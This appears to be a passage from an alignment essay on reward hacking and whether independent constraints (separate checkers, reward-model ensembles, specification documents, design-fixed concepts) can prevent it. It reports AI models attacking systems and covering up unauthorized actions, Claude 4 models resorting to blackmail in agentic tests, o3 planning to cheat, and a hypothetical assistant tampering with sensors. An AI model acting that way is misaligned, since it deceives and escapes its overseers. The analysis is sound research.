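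Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that direct training on the dilemmas generalised badly. They show that explanations generalise better than bare examples on certain tests, while Lindsey describes alignment training as a whole and draws on experience with newer models.

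### A constraint from the same ratings

The main objection to a sortal constraint is that it can go wrong in the same way as the objective it is meant to protect. Suppose designers train a second network to distinguish real success from the appearance of success, using labels from the same raters. Raters who mistake a claw in front of a camera for a grasp will label it as real success. The second network will learn their error and approve the behaviour it was supposed to catch. Similarly, the constraint on "Turnip" changed when the villagers came to think of its bearer as an animal.

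Using several reward models doesn't remove the problem if they all learn from the same mistaken ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that such ensembles can make language models more robust but don't eliminate reward hacking. An agent that is still learning its objective may even shift the evidence it learns from towards objectives that are easier to satisfy, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes.

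The natural reply is to get the constraint from another source. Hibbard puts it in the agent's design, and Srivastava and colleagues get their list of attributes from a language model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss its specification, a description of how it should behave, before fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications.

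This is good evidence that an independent source can determine what later training leaves open. For example, if accuracy and length always coincide in the ratings, documents that present accuracy as the goal could lead the model to pursue accuracy rather than length. A constraint is less likely to survive training that rewards breaking it, and the constitution that Khursheed and colleagues taught their models gave little lasting protection against such training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements did last through reinforcement learning, but they saw no sign that this training had been encouraging the misbehaviour.

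An independent check also helps less under strong optimisation. Suppose raters accept 20 per cent of false answers, and a separate check also accepts 20 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, only 4 per cent of false answers pass both. If a system writes ten false answers, the chance that at least one passes both is 34 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if the raters were the only check. But if it writes 100, the chance that at least one passes both is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

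And an independent source may have its own errors. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail mainly because their safety training had included few situations in which they acted as agents, so in those situations they fell back on what they had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Pretraining was independent of any rater, but it had given the models a wrong idea of how an AI behaves.

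### When the constraint is wrong

A constraint can also exclude the right target. Suppose a building manager asks an assistant to repair a faulty thermometer. The assistant succeeds if the thermometer gives correct readings, but a rule against objectives about sensor readings would exclude this goal. The nearest permitted target might be the temperature of the rooms, so the assistant could adjust the heating and leave the thermometer broken. Designers could add an exception for repairs, but an agent might then be able to treat tampering with its own sensors as a repair.

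Worse, the kind named in the constraint may not exist. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. The altruist wants to know whose welfare matters but has the wrong concept for it. If someone from that period had built a machine to protect only beings with souls, the machine might have found nothing in its world model that fit the concept. It might also have matched "soul" to something like the ability to speak, and then ignored the suffering of animals and infants while still satisfying its constraint.

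Our own concepts of welfare or consciousness may be similarly mistaken. A constraint fixed in a system's design would preserve the mistake, while one the system could revise might drift, as the constraint on "Turnip" did. One commenter on the post suggests that this is less of a problem with language models, because they learn from enough human writing to work out what people mean even by a confused concept. That may well be true, but o3 still planned to cheat even though it could tell METR that its cheating wasn't what the user intended.
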